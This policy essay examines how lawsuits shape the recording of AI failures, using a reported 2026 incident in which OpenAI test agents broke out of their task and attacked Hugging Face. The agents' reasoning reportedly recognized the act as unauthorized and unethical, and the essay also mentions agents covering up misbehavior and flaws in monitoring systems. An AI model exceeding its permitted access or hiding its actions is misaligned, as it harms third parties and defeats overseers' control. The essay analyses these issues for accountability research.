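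Before publication, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty excerpts, citing intellectual property. The researchers' private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100, so the public version paraphrases the rest. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the redactions METR points out.

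METR took no payment apart from the free computing. But it acknowledges in a footnote that its researchers knew they "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment in drafting, editing and agreeing to redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. The effect was probably greatest on tone and emphasis, which METR also revised after feedback from OpenAI, and least on the counts of agents and messages.

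METR praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions and supplying more data on request, and called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. The praise seems deserved for the transcripts, because OpenAI could have stopped after the first two days, when the researchers had only the transcripts it had selected. Instead, it twice invited them back to fix the problems they had identified.

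In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) was more critical of the information released to the public. She emphasized how short a period the researchers had examined. She also noted that OpenAI's report omitted the exact prompt it had given the agents and the messages they had left for one another, some of which its staff had already shown at a security conference. Hugging Face's report, by contrast, included lines of code and evidence from its systems. METR provides some of the missing detail about the instructions. It reports that the agents' prompts included an instruction to use only the intended weakness and a warning that they would fail otherwise.

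### The states ask for everything

On August 3, between the researchers' visits, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of material, including everything about the attack, the research model and any earlier intrusions by its agents. They warned that OpenAI could face sanctions for spoliation, which means destroying or failing to preserve evidence. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* calls this kind of letter the standard first step before a lawsuit. METR hadn't yet published its findings, so the attorneys general repeated the explanation that the agents had wanted an answer key.

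OpenAI very likely had a duty to preserve the logs before the letter arrived. By July 20 it knew that its agents had probably broken into another company, which is a much clearer reason to expect a lawsuit than 400 mistaken refunds.

On August 24 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, an order to hand over records, to OpenAI as part of an investigation under the state's deceptive trade practices law. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests. The state requests all documents on the attack and the testing that led to it, plus the names of everyone involved and of any employee who had raised concerns about the safety of model testing. If a relevant document no longer exists, OpenAI must identify who destroyed it, when, how and why. It may redact a document only for privilege, and must list each redaction with its legal basis.

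Those instructions would make selective retention harder to hide. A company that had deleted the logs of its worst runs would have to describe what was missing when it handed over the rest. It might not be able to describe a log that nobody read before the software deleted it, though.

### LASST's lawsuit

On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The lawsuit asks the court to stop OpenAI's AI agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law by "knowingly and without permission" accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing others to access them (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit."

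LASST also relies on a California law, in effect since January 2026, that stops a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." OpenAI therefore couldn't escape liability just by producing transcripts in which the agents came up with the attack themselves. But the law only removes a defense, and LASST still has to satisfy the "knowingly" requirement to prove its case.

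Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards. OpenAI says it didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20, after the attack was over. The June and July alerts are probably better evidence than the transcripts of what OpenAI knew, because they show what employees had seen. METR found that the agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. A court would face a new and difficult question in deciding whether what an agent wrote could count as the company's knowledge, especially if no employee had read it.

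### California's lawsuit

CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that the state had demanded information about a series of incidents. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes the subpoena as part of a broader investigation into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

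California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used an environment with known flaws to test models it knew were dangerous. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable." According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state also alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents the company knew about. California says its subpoenas produced "just a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

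OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. In Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, he points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards, and says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to. He disputes California's general picture of an uncooperative company but doesn't explain what OpenAI gave the state or why it redacted that material.

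The state wants a court to change OpenAI's practices, make it give up the profits from those practices and return money that others lost. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, each defendant would owe $200,000, but if it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million users, each would owe $2.5 billion. A detailed list of incidents could therefore lead to small penalties for the incidents themselves, but much larger ones if it helped prove that the company's public assurances were false.

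### What researchers saw and what California says it received

| | METR and Redwood researchers | California, according to its complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the attack | About 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI attested were unredacted, and the main message board | Mostly public information |
| Other incidents | Outside the agreed scope | A total of over 80, without full details |
| OpenAI's communications | Conversations with nine researchers in some depth | A few dozen external communications, redacted |
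| Limits on use | OpenAI could redact the published report | The state can use what it receives to seek penalties |

The right-hand column is one side's allegation, and Smalley doesn't say whether California specifically asked for transcripts. Large document requests often take months, and a company has good reason to be careful with logs that contain attack methods and other people's credentials. These explanations would be weaker for the 1,300 transcripts, because OpenAI had already collected them by mid-August and giving a regulator a copy under strict confidentiality terms would have taken little extra work.

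The difference in risk probably explains much of the contrast. METR agreed to study the agents' behavior but not OpenAI's safeguards, while California is trying to prove that the company was careless and deceptive. Showing METR the logs still had a legal downside for OpenAI, because anyone suing the company can now read METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could see the report first, correct it and remove confidential details, which no defendant can do with a state's complaint.

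The researchers' detailed access also wouldn't have answered California's main questions. A transcript can show that an agent found a way onto the internet at a certain time, but not why an employee decided on June 27 to let the test continue. To learn that, the state needs the alert, the staff's messages and the names of the people who read them. Internal emails, though, might be misleading about what the agents did, because the employees who wrote them in July didn't yet understand the attack.

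Some of what METR couldn't publish may still reach a regulator. Alabama's subpoena covers both drafts and final documents, so it appears to include OpenAI's copy of the private report, which has more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI might claim privilege, but Alabama isn't a party to the agreement between OpenAI and the researchers that set the thirty-excerpt limit.

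## Does fear of lawsuits change how failures are recorded and studied?

Cybersecurity, medicine and environmental regulation offer better evidence than the Hugging Face case on whether fear of lawsuits changes how companies record or study failures. A single case can't show what companies generally do, whereas researchers in those fields have interviewed investigators and compared places with different laws. Fear of lawsuits seems to have its clearest effect on written explanations of what went wrong. Its effect on whether anyone reports a failure at all is weaker and more disputed.

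### Breach investigations without a report

A company that discovers hackers in its network often calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires a forensic firm to work out how the hackers got in. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) reports that outside lawyers directed 49% of the investigations that CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company, carried out in 2020.

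One reason for this arrangement is privilege. In the United States, *attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and courts extend it to consultants whose help the lawyer needs. *Work-product protection* covers material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, such as those in an agent's log.

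The bank Capital One tried to use this protection after a hacker stole data on about 100 million of its customers. The day after discovering the theft in July 2019, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. Together they hired the forensic firm Mandiant to investigate under the law firm's direction. Mandiant's report gave a timeline, explained which defenses had failed and recommended repairs. When customers sued, Capital One refused to hand over the report.

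A magistrate judge ordered Capital One to produce Mandiant's report on the breach, and the district court upheld the order in June 2020, according to National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute* (2020). To withhold the report, Capital One had to show that Mandiant wouldn't have written substantially the same one without the lawsuit, according to Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege*. It couldn't, partly because it already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach. The report had also gone to many employees outside the legal department and to external auditors and regulators, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020). Federal courts had rejected similar claims over breaches at Premera Blue Cross in 2017 and Dominion Dental in 2019.

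The decision is defensible, because a company shouldn't be able to keep ordinary engineering work secret by routing it through a law firm. But it also means a company weakens its claim to privilege when it gives the report to the people who could use it.

Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with breaches. All 23 lawyers said they didn't always encourage a final written report, and about half routinely told investigators not to write one. One lawyer said that about 75% of cases had a written report before *Capital One* and at most 25% did afterward. An investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5% of cases.

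When investigators did write a report, lawyers helped shape it. One lawyer's guidelines banned adjectives and adverbs. A former investigator remembered two or three days of argument over whether to call a server vulnerable. Several lawyers particularly wanted to avoid written recommendations, because a client that received nine and followed three would struggle to explain a later breach that one of the other six would have prevented.

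Lawyers were also more willing to commission a report if the company had good security or was unlikely to face a lawsuit. Suppose 40 of 100 breached companies had good security and 60 had bad security, and lawyers commissioned reports for half of the first group but only 5% of the second. Of the 23 reports, 20 would be about companies with good security. An insurer that studied those reports would conclude that 87% of breached companies had good security, when the true figure was 40%. This skews the record just as selective retention would, but a court couldn't punish it as spoliation because nobody deleted anything.

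Most of the investigators thought that companies learned less without a written report. Employees who heard an oral briefing might leave, and IT managers had no document to help them argue for a bigger budget. One investigator pointed out that no one would read a client 7,000 network addresses to block or allow. Many lawyers thought oral advice was good enough, but several disagreed.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common these practices are or exactly what causes them. Lawyers also have motives other than fear of lawsuits. Insisting on privilege keeps them in charge of the investigation, and some dismissed written recommendations as marketing by forensic firms. Still, the lawyers had little reason to invent practices that make them look bad, and the investigators described the same practices.

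The researchers found much less effect on security work before a breach. Some lawyers toned down alarming assessments or left unfavorable ones in draft. But most interviewees thought companies had good reason to keep testing, because preventing a breach was worth far more than avoiding an embarrassing document. This is some evidence against Wagner's theory of deliberate ignorance, at least for faults that hurt the company itself. A company might be less eager to look for faults that mostly hurt other people.

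An AI company would find it harder to rely on oral briefings, because engineers have to create labels, tests or new examples to retrain an agent. These records show what the engineers changed, but not necessarily why the failure happened or who already knew about it.

### Do doctors report more errors when they are harder to sue?

Hospitals ask staff to file an *incident report* when something goes wrong, but staff often don't. *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (Schwartz, 2013) cites a study of three large hospitals, all known for their work on safety, where voluntary reporting missed 90% of the cases in which medical care harmed a patient.

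Many doctors say fear of legal consequences discourages them from reporting or disclosing errors. *Conditions that influence the impact of malpractice litigation risk on physicians' behavior* (Renkema, Broekhuis and Ahaus, 2014) cites a review that identified fear of legal consequences and disciplinary action as an important barrier to reporting. In a Malaysian survey, *The intention to disclose medical errors among doctors in a referral hospital*, most doctors said they would tell patients about errors if the patients were unlikely to sue. But people don't always know or admit their motives, and a doctor may find it easier to mention fear of lawsuits than embarrassment.

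Comparisons of what doctors actually do give this explanation less support. Schwartz collects several:

- Doctors in New Zealand, which compensates injured patients without requiring them to prove fault, underreport errors almost as much as American doctors.
- A 2003 survey of all fifty US states found about the same underreporting in systems that promised confidentiality and those that didn't.
- Doctors in specialties that attract few lawsuits don't report errors more reliably than those in specialties that attract many, such as obstetrics.

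*US and Canadian physicians' attitudes and experiences regarding disclosing errors to patients* (2006) surveyed 2,637 doctors in two American states and Canada. The two countries have different malpractice systems, but doctors' attitudes were similar. Almost all (98%) supported telling patients about serious errors, and 58% had done so at least once. Doctors who thought a lawsuit was more likely were no less supportive of disclosure. But the odds of stronger support were 58% higher among doctors who believed that disclosure made patients less likely to sue, and 43% higher among Canadians.

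All these comparisons could miss a real effect of fear if doctors misunderstand the law. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the medical journal *JAMA*, notes that doctors' understanding of the law tends to be incomplete and doesn't respond to actual differences in their risk of being sued. A doctor who is equally afraid under a mild law and a harsh one will hide the same errors under both. In that case, fear does lead doctors to hide errors, but changing the law may not reduce that fear.

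Some other barriers to reporting are mundane. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* surveyed 39 surgeons and trainees and found that the main problems included a lack of timely feedback and visible action after a report. The hospital's reaction may also matter. Renkema and colleagues interviewed 22 people in the Netherlands, only five of them practicing physicians. One interviewee, a safety official, described a hospital that protected doctors who reported a serious accident themselves, showed regret and cooperated fully, unless they had been reckless.

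The US Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 on the theory that fear of lawsuits suppresses information. The act lets hospitals send reports and analyses of errors to a *patient safety organization*, which looks for patterns across many hospitals. With narrow exceptions, nobody can obtain this material in discovery or use it in court. The protection doesn't cover a patient's medical record, so a hospital can't hide a chart by sending in a copy. A similar law for AI accidents would protect the engineer's analysis of the wrong refunds but not the agent's log.

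In 2019 the US health department's inspector general reported that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and that almost all of them found it valuable. Hospitals are evidently willing to share analyses under legal protection. But joining is voluntary, and hospitals that join may already take safety more seriously than others, so these figures don't show whether the Act led anyone to report more errors.

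Schwartz's research suggests that hospitals became more open despite the risk of lawsuits. She interviewed 35 people responsible for risk and safety in hospitals and surveyed more than 5,000 members of a national organization of risk managers, of whom 413 (about 8%) responded. Participants described hospitals that had once been secretive but increasingly discussed errors with patients and staff. With so few responses, the survey may overrepresent the more open hospitals. Her respondents were also mostly managers, who may not know what doctors leave out.

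One reason they gave for this openness was that the law kept internal discussions of errors confidential. Every US state gives some protection to *peer review*, in which doctors assess one another's work. This protection may explain much of the contrast with cybersecurity. A hospital manager could write an analysis fairly confident that a patient's lawyer wouldn't get it, while many breach lawyers lost that confidence after *Capital One*. Fear of lawsuits probably influences people who write official explanations with a lawyer's advice more than it influences a tired doctor deciding whether to fill out a form.

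### What happened when a hospital admitted its mistakes

Companies would have less reason to hide failures if admitting them cost little. In July 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began admitting fault and offering compensation whenever its own investigation of a claim found a medical error. If it found none, it explained its reasoning and defended itself. By February 2003 it had fully integrated the program with its safety work and was also looking for injuries that patients hadn't complained about.

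Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*, examined 1,131 claims from July 1995 to September 2007. They compared the period before the program with the period after its full introduction:

| Monthly rate per 100,000 patient encounters | Before | After | Ratio, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new claims | 7.03 | 4.52 | 0.64 (0.44–0.95) |
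| Claims that became lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 | 0.35 (0.22–0.58) |
| All other claims | 4.90 | 3.77 | 0.77 (0.52–1.14) |

Lawsuits fell by almost two-thirds. The fall in other claims could have been chance, since its confidence interval includes 1 (no change). Average liability costs relative to the hospital's revenue fell by 59%, and the median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 to 0.95 years.

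The program may account for only part of the improvement. A before-and-after study can't separate a program's effect from everything else that changed, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study. If claims at this hospital would have fallen by 20% anyway, the rate would have dropped to 5.62 without the program, and the program would be responsible for only 44% of the improvement. The hospital also had its own insurance company and often took legal responsibility itself, so it could settle claims more easily than many other hospitals could.

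The figures have other limits as evidence about honesty. The hospital didn't record whether a patient or its own disclosure prompted each claim. The researchers counted claims and costs rather than incident reports, so they couldn't tell whether staff had become more willing to record errors.

A later study with a better design, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), compared trends at four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar program with trends at hospitals that didn't. New claims and legal defense costs improved at some of the four. Other outcomes showed no significant change, and no hospital's liability trends got worse. Michigan's large savings may therefore be unusual, but neither study found the surge in claims that many hospitals had feared.

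Admitting errors might still be riskier for an AI company than for a hospital. A hospital usually admits an error to one patient or family. If the broadband company admits that its agent often uses outdated lists, it could give thousands of customers a reason to check their bills.

### Companies that inspect themselves

Environmental regulators in the United States have tried both secrecy and leniency to encourage companies to look for their own violations. Starting with Oregon in 1993, more than twenty states passed laws that made voluntary environmental audits privileged, or gave companies immunity for violations they found and reported. The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed the privilege and instead adopted an Audit Policy in 1995 that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and promptly fix a violation.

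Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) examines which facilities reported their own violations under the federal policy. Facilities were more likely to report if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, which gave them reason to expect scrutiny, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported.

Short and Toffel followed this up in 2010 with a study of industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, using data from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had promised to police themselves were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

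These studies can't count violations that nobody found, and regulators don't choose their targets at random. A facility that has just been inspected may simply have more to report. The results also concern penalties from regulators rather than lawsuits by injured people, and they support immunity more directly than privilege. A company immune from a fine may still have to give its audit to a neighbor who sues over a polluted well, but privilege could keep the audit from both the regulator and the neighbor.

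### Google's disappearing chats

The clearest evidence that an AI developer changed its record-keeping because of lawsuits comes from antitrust cases against Google. For years, Google's internal messaging system deleted one-to-one chats after 24 hours unless an employee turned chat history on. The company kept this default while it had a duty to preserve evidence, and left employees to decide which chats to save.

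Epic Games sued Google over its app store, in a case heard by Judge James Donato. Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps to preserve the chats. In March 2023, Donato found that Google had intended to keep them from being used in the lawsuit, which satisfied Rule 37(e)'s intent test. He later told jurors they could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google, and in December they found for Epic.

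Two other federal judges criticized Google's practices but imposed no sanctions. Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, said sanctions wouldn't have changed his decision on liability. But he concluded that Google had learned from earlier antitrust cases and trained its employees not to create damaging evidence. Leonie Brinkema, who ruled against Google over advertising technology in April 2025, also criticized its misuse of attorney-client privilege.

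Those cases show that a company can teach thousands of employees to communicate with a future lawsuit in mind. They concerned competition rather than accidents, so they don't show that Google's engineers avoid writing about safety failures. An agent's log is harder to control than what employees write because software produces it during the run, although training can make the agent's reasoning less revealing. The employees' discussion of the log is easier to lose, and it may be the only evidence of what they knew.

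### What lawsuits bring to light

Lawsuits can also uncover failures that a company's reporting system missed. The vast majority of people in Schwartz's study said information from lawsuits had helped them identify and address errors. Patients' claims revealed problems that nobody had reported, and sworn testimony and documents from discovery supplied details that the hospital hadn't known. *Malpractice Claims and Incident Reporting* compared claims with incident reports and found little overlap, which suggests a hospital needs both.

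In the best-known example, the professional society of American anesthesiologists studied the files of closed malpractice claims. Schwartz notes that many people credit this work with significantly reducing the risk of anesthesia errors. Lawsuits have also revealed records at technology companies. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* recovered crash data that Tesla had said it didn't have, and the publishers suing OpenAI obtained an order for the Project Giraffe logs.

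Claims are a poor sample of failures, though, because few injured patients sue and some lawsuits have no merit. They also take a long time to resolve, with a median of 1.36 years at Michigan before its program. In that time, a company that released a new checkpoint every five hours would have replaced its agent almost 2,400 times. Most of what the company could still learn from the claim would be about itself, such as why nobody responded to a warning.

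The prospect of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason to document their precautions. Some breach lawyers request a report so that a heavily regulated client can show it responded properly. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that a judge would see the absence of a report or recommendations as an obvious attempt to hide information. But this incentive is strongest when the company has behaved well, so companies could end up with detailed records of careful testing and very little about the failures that the tests missed.

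The overall effect of lawsuits on safety is uncertain even in medicine. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no association between the risk of liability and the quality of care. The *JAMA* editorial objected that the review pooled subtle changes in state law with other measures, such as claims and insurance premiums, which may have hidden a real effect. If the null result is right, liability doesn't prevent much harm, but it also doesn't suppress enough information to make care noticeably worse, unless the two effects cancel out.

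### Is there evidence from AI companies?

There is little direct evidence from AI companies. Nobody appears to have published an interview study of AI incidents like Schwarcz and colleagues', or a survey asking engineers whether lawyers have told them not to write down a failure. METR admitted that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside researchers, which is a rare first-hand account, but of an investigator's caution rather than a developer's. Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability can discourage thorough reporting. This is a reasonable prediction, but they didn't measure the effect.

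Fear of liability could explain how little California says it received from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI also published a technical report with dates that could help a plaintiff, which a company concerned only about lawsuits probably wouldn't have done.

Researchers would have trouble measuring the effect because they have no reliable count of AI failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that even the definition of an incident varies. The public AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is based mainly on harm that has already happened. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, covers one kind of failure before it does any harm: a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Older high-risk industries have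 systems for collecting reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

The 400 wrong refunds would probably fall outside both legal definitions. If the broadband company's lawyer asked for an oral report, regulators might never learn that anything was missing.

Even with automatic logging, finding failures depends partly on employees' willingness to report them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company could keep every log and still miss many failures if the employees who noticed them preferred not to put them in writing.

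## Which rules could keep records usable for learning and available to courts?

Fear of lawsuits seems to affect what people write about a failure more than what software records during it, so the two kinds of record probably need different rules. Logs mainly need protection from deletion and alteration, while the engineers who explain them may need some protection from the consequences of writing honestly. Lawmakers could combine five proposals that each address part of this problem.

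### Keeping risky logs for longer

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers, and the companies that use their agents, store complete logs for a default period, with codes in place of users' names. A company would extend the period if the logs were needed for an investigation. It could also extend the period before anything had gone wrong where accidents were more likely or more severe, such as with agents that help with financial decisions, can make purchases from a user's account, or view information about weapons.

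The refund agent moves money, so the longer period could have applied from the start. Ezell and colleagues don't suggest a number of days, but the choice matters a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the complaints about an agent arrive within 60 days of the accident, half of the rest within the next 60, and so on. A company that kept logs for 30 days would still have the log for 29% of the complaints. If it kept them for 180 days, it would have the log for 88%.

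The proposal also covers records outside the log. Developers would keep a change log describing the training data, feedback and methods behind each new version of a model. They would also record the state of each tool before, during and after a run. After a serious accident, investigators might need secure access to the same version of the model, so somebody would have to keep the checkpoint. In the refund case, these records could help show whether a recent update had made the agent more likely to use January's list.

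A retention rule works only if somebody enforces it. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that, without regulation, their proposal depends on companies' cooperation. In the keep-or-delete example, it took a $960,000 penalty to prevent a log from being deleted after training, because only one log in 1,000 reached a lawsuit. If an auditor checked one log in 100, a $96,000 fine would have the same effect.

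The main drawback is the risk to privacy. A hacker who broke into a 180-day store would find six times as many records as in a 30-day store, and most would concern people who never had a complaint. Records would still be missing for customers with zero-retention agreements. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in those cases, and suggest that strict eligibility rules for such agreements could at least reduce misuse.

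Deciding who should classify the risk is also hard. A company that labels its billing agent dangerous creates evidence that it foresaw any later accident, so it has a reason to label everything ordinary. Lawmakers could avoid this by listing the risky settings themselves, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems.

### Sealing one copy

A company could keep a working copy and an evidence copy of each log. The training team would clean, score and de-identify the working copy. The company would store the evidence copy unaltered where the training team couldn't edit it, and lawyers or investigators would open it only when they needed it.

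A *hash chain* makes later changes to the evidence copy detectable. Software calculates a short code for each entry from that entry and the previous code, so each code also depends on all earlier entries. A toy version starts with a code of zero. For each new entry, it multiplies the previous code by 5, adds the number in the entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new code.

| Entry in the refund log | Original code | If someone changes January to March | If someone deletes the 400-name entry |
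|---|---|---|---|
| Month of the list: 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Names on the list: 400 | 17 | 27 | Missing |
| Dollars paid to each: 30 | 18 | 68 | 35 |

At 2:02 p.m. the company sends the last code, 18, to an outside custodian. If the customer's expert recalculates the chain on day 40 and gets 68 or 35, that proves the file has changed. The toy formula has only 97 possible codes, so a forger could easily find an altered file that also produces 18. Real hash functions produce codes so long that this is impractical.

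The custodian is essential because an employee who controlled the whole chain could change an entry and recalculate every later code. The custodian never has to read the log, which helps protect privacy, but it has to receive the codes often. If the company sent them once a day, an employee would have up to a day to change an entry before the custodian received its code.

A chain, like a single hash, can't show that an entry was false when the software wrote it. If the refund agent had recorded January's list as March's, the codes would have been 3, 27 and 68 from the start. The custodian would have stored 68, and the expert's check on day 40 would have succeeded.

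Separate software that the agent can't alter should record the agent's tool calls. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that companies should treat an agent's transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input, and protect the recording systems as critical to security. This may be difficult even for a large developer. METR reported in October 2026 that two researchers had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

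Sealing would change a company's incentives most if every run had a consecutive number. The custodian could then notice any gap, and in the keep-or-delete example a fine of just over $960 for each unexplained gap would deter deletion. The gap would show which record was missing but not why, so a plaintiff would still have to prove intent to get the harshest sanctions under Rule 37(e). A company could also avoid the system by never registering a run, although the payment processor's records would still show 400 payments with no matching run.

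Deleting one customer's entry to meet an erasure request would break the chain. Engineers can solve this by chaining the hashes of the entries instead of the entries themselves, so the company can delete an entry's text and keep its hash. They should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and delete that number along with the text. Otherwise, someone could guess a name and an amount and check whether the hash matched.

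A more serious objection is that the sealed store would hold the company's most sensitive records, unredacted, in one place. The company would pay to protect a file that mostly helps its opponents. But the store would also let an honest company show that it hadn't doctored a log that supported its defense.

### What aviation protects

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air accidents. Under 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), nobody can use any part of the Board's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over that accident. The Board's regulations apply this ban to the report containing its conclusions and finding of probable cause. Courts can still use the investigators' separate factual reports, and investigators can testify about what they observed, though generally not about their opinions.

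If an AI agency worked this way, the jury in the customer's lawsuit could learn that the network database returned an error and that the agent then opened January's list. The jury couldn't hear the agency's conclusion that the accident happened because nobody had written a check on the names. An outside expert could study the same facts and testify to the same conclusion, but the customer would have to pay for that expert.

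Aviation also has a voluntary system for less serious events, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send in reports, and NASA removes the names before adding the reports to its database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, can't use the reports to punish anyone unless they concern an accident or a crime. It also usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

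Because the system excludes accidents, an AI version would protect the employee who noticed the wrong list just before the agent paid anyone, but not the company after the agent had made 400 payments. It would also protect people from a regulator, but not from an injured customer. These limits reduce the harm to victims, and the protection would still cover near misses, for which AI has no widely used reporting system.

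An agent's log is mostly like a flight recorder. Software writes it automatically, before anyone knows there will be an accident, and without anyone having to admit a mistake. A confession needs protection because the person could stay silent, but protecting a log would do little to change what the log records.

Aircraft carry two recorders, though, and American law treats them differently. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed and altitude. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation, which section 1154(a) generally keeps out of discovery. A judge can allow discovery after reviewing the recording privately, if a party couldn't otherwise get a fair trial, but must then limit how the parties use it.

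An agent's tool calls resemble flight data. Its chain of thought is only loosely comparable to cockpit conversation, which is protected mainly for the pilots' privacy. A developer who wants to keep raw reasoning secret is usually worried about competitors. A confidentiality order can address that concern and also cover any customer details in the reasoning.

Aviation law also requires airlines to carry recorders, so an airline that fears a lawsuit can't switch them off, but the broadband company could record less. Leaving logs unprotected therefore works best if the law also requires companies to keep specific records. An engineer's account of why the agent failed is much closer to a confession than a log is, and is the better candidate for protection.

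The NTSB's methods may also favor companies. The Board lets airlines and manufacturers help with the technical work, but excludes anyone who represents injured people or insurers. The companies bring expertise that investigators might not find elsewhere, but this also means that a possible defendant helps establish the facts that a court will later see.

### Compulsory incident reports

Three recent laws require companies to report some AI incidents to a government. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most advanced models. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems.

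| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Probably little effect before the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours, in the version signed in December 2025 | 15 days |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not stated in the early summary | 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
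| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A state office | National market surveillance authority |

New York's 72-hour period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). AI Law Wiki reports that amendments signed by the governor in March 2026 brought the state's RAISE Act closer to California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) confirms the starting date.

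California requires very little detail in incident reports. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, lists the same four items for New York. Neither state requires the report to include a log. Europe may require more. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft code of practice that would have developers of the most powerful models report the chain of events and analyze its root cause.

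The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that SB 53 exempts the reports from California's Public Records Act but lets officials share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. This exemption isn't a privilege, so an injured person could probably still request the developer's own copy in discovery, and a judge would decide whether the jury could see it. IRMI notes that New York's attorney general enforces the RAISE Act and that private individuals can't sue under it. They would have to rely on other law, such as negligence.

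These deadlines can lead companies to report a mistaken explanation. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, 2026. If the attack had qualified under both laws, OpenAI's reports would have been due on July 23 under the 72-hour deadline and August 4 under the 15-day deadline. In both, OpenAI would probably have said that the agents wanted an answer key, the explanation that METR corrected in late August.

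If a plaintiff could present an early guess as an admission, lawyers would make the short and plain statement as vague as possible. Berman and Oberfield say New York tried to ease this worry by letting companies distinguish what they controlled from what third parties controlled. Article 73 lets a company file an incomplete report first and a complete one later. That seems better because the company can correct itself.

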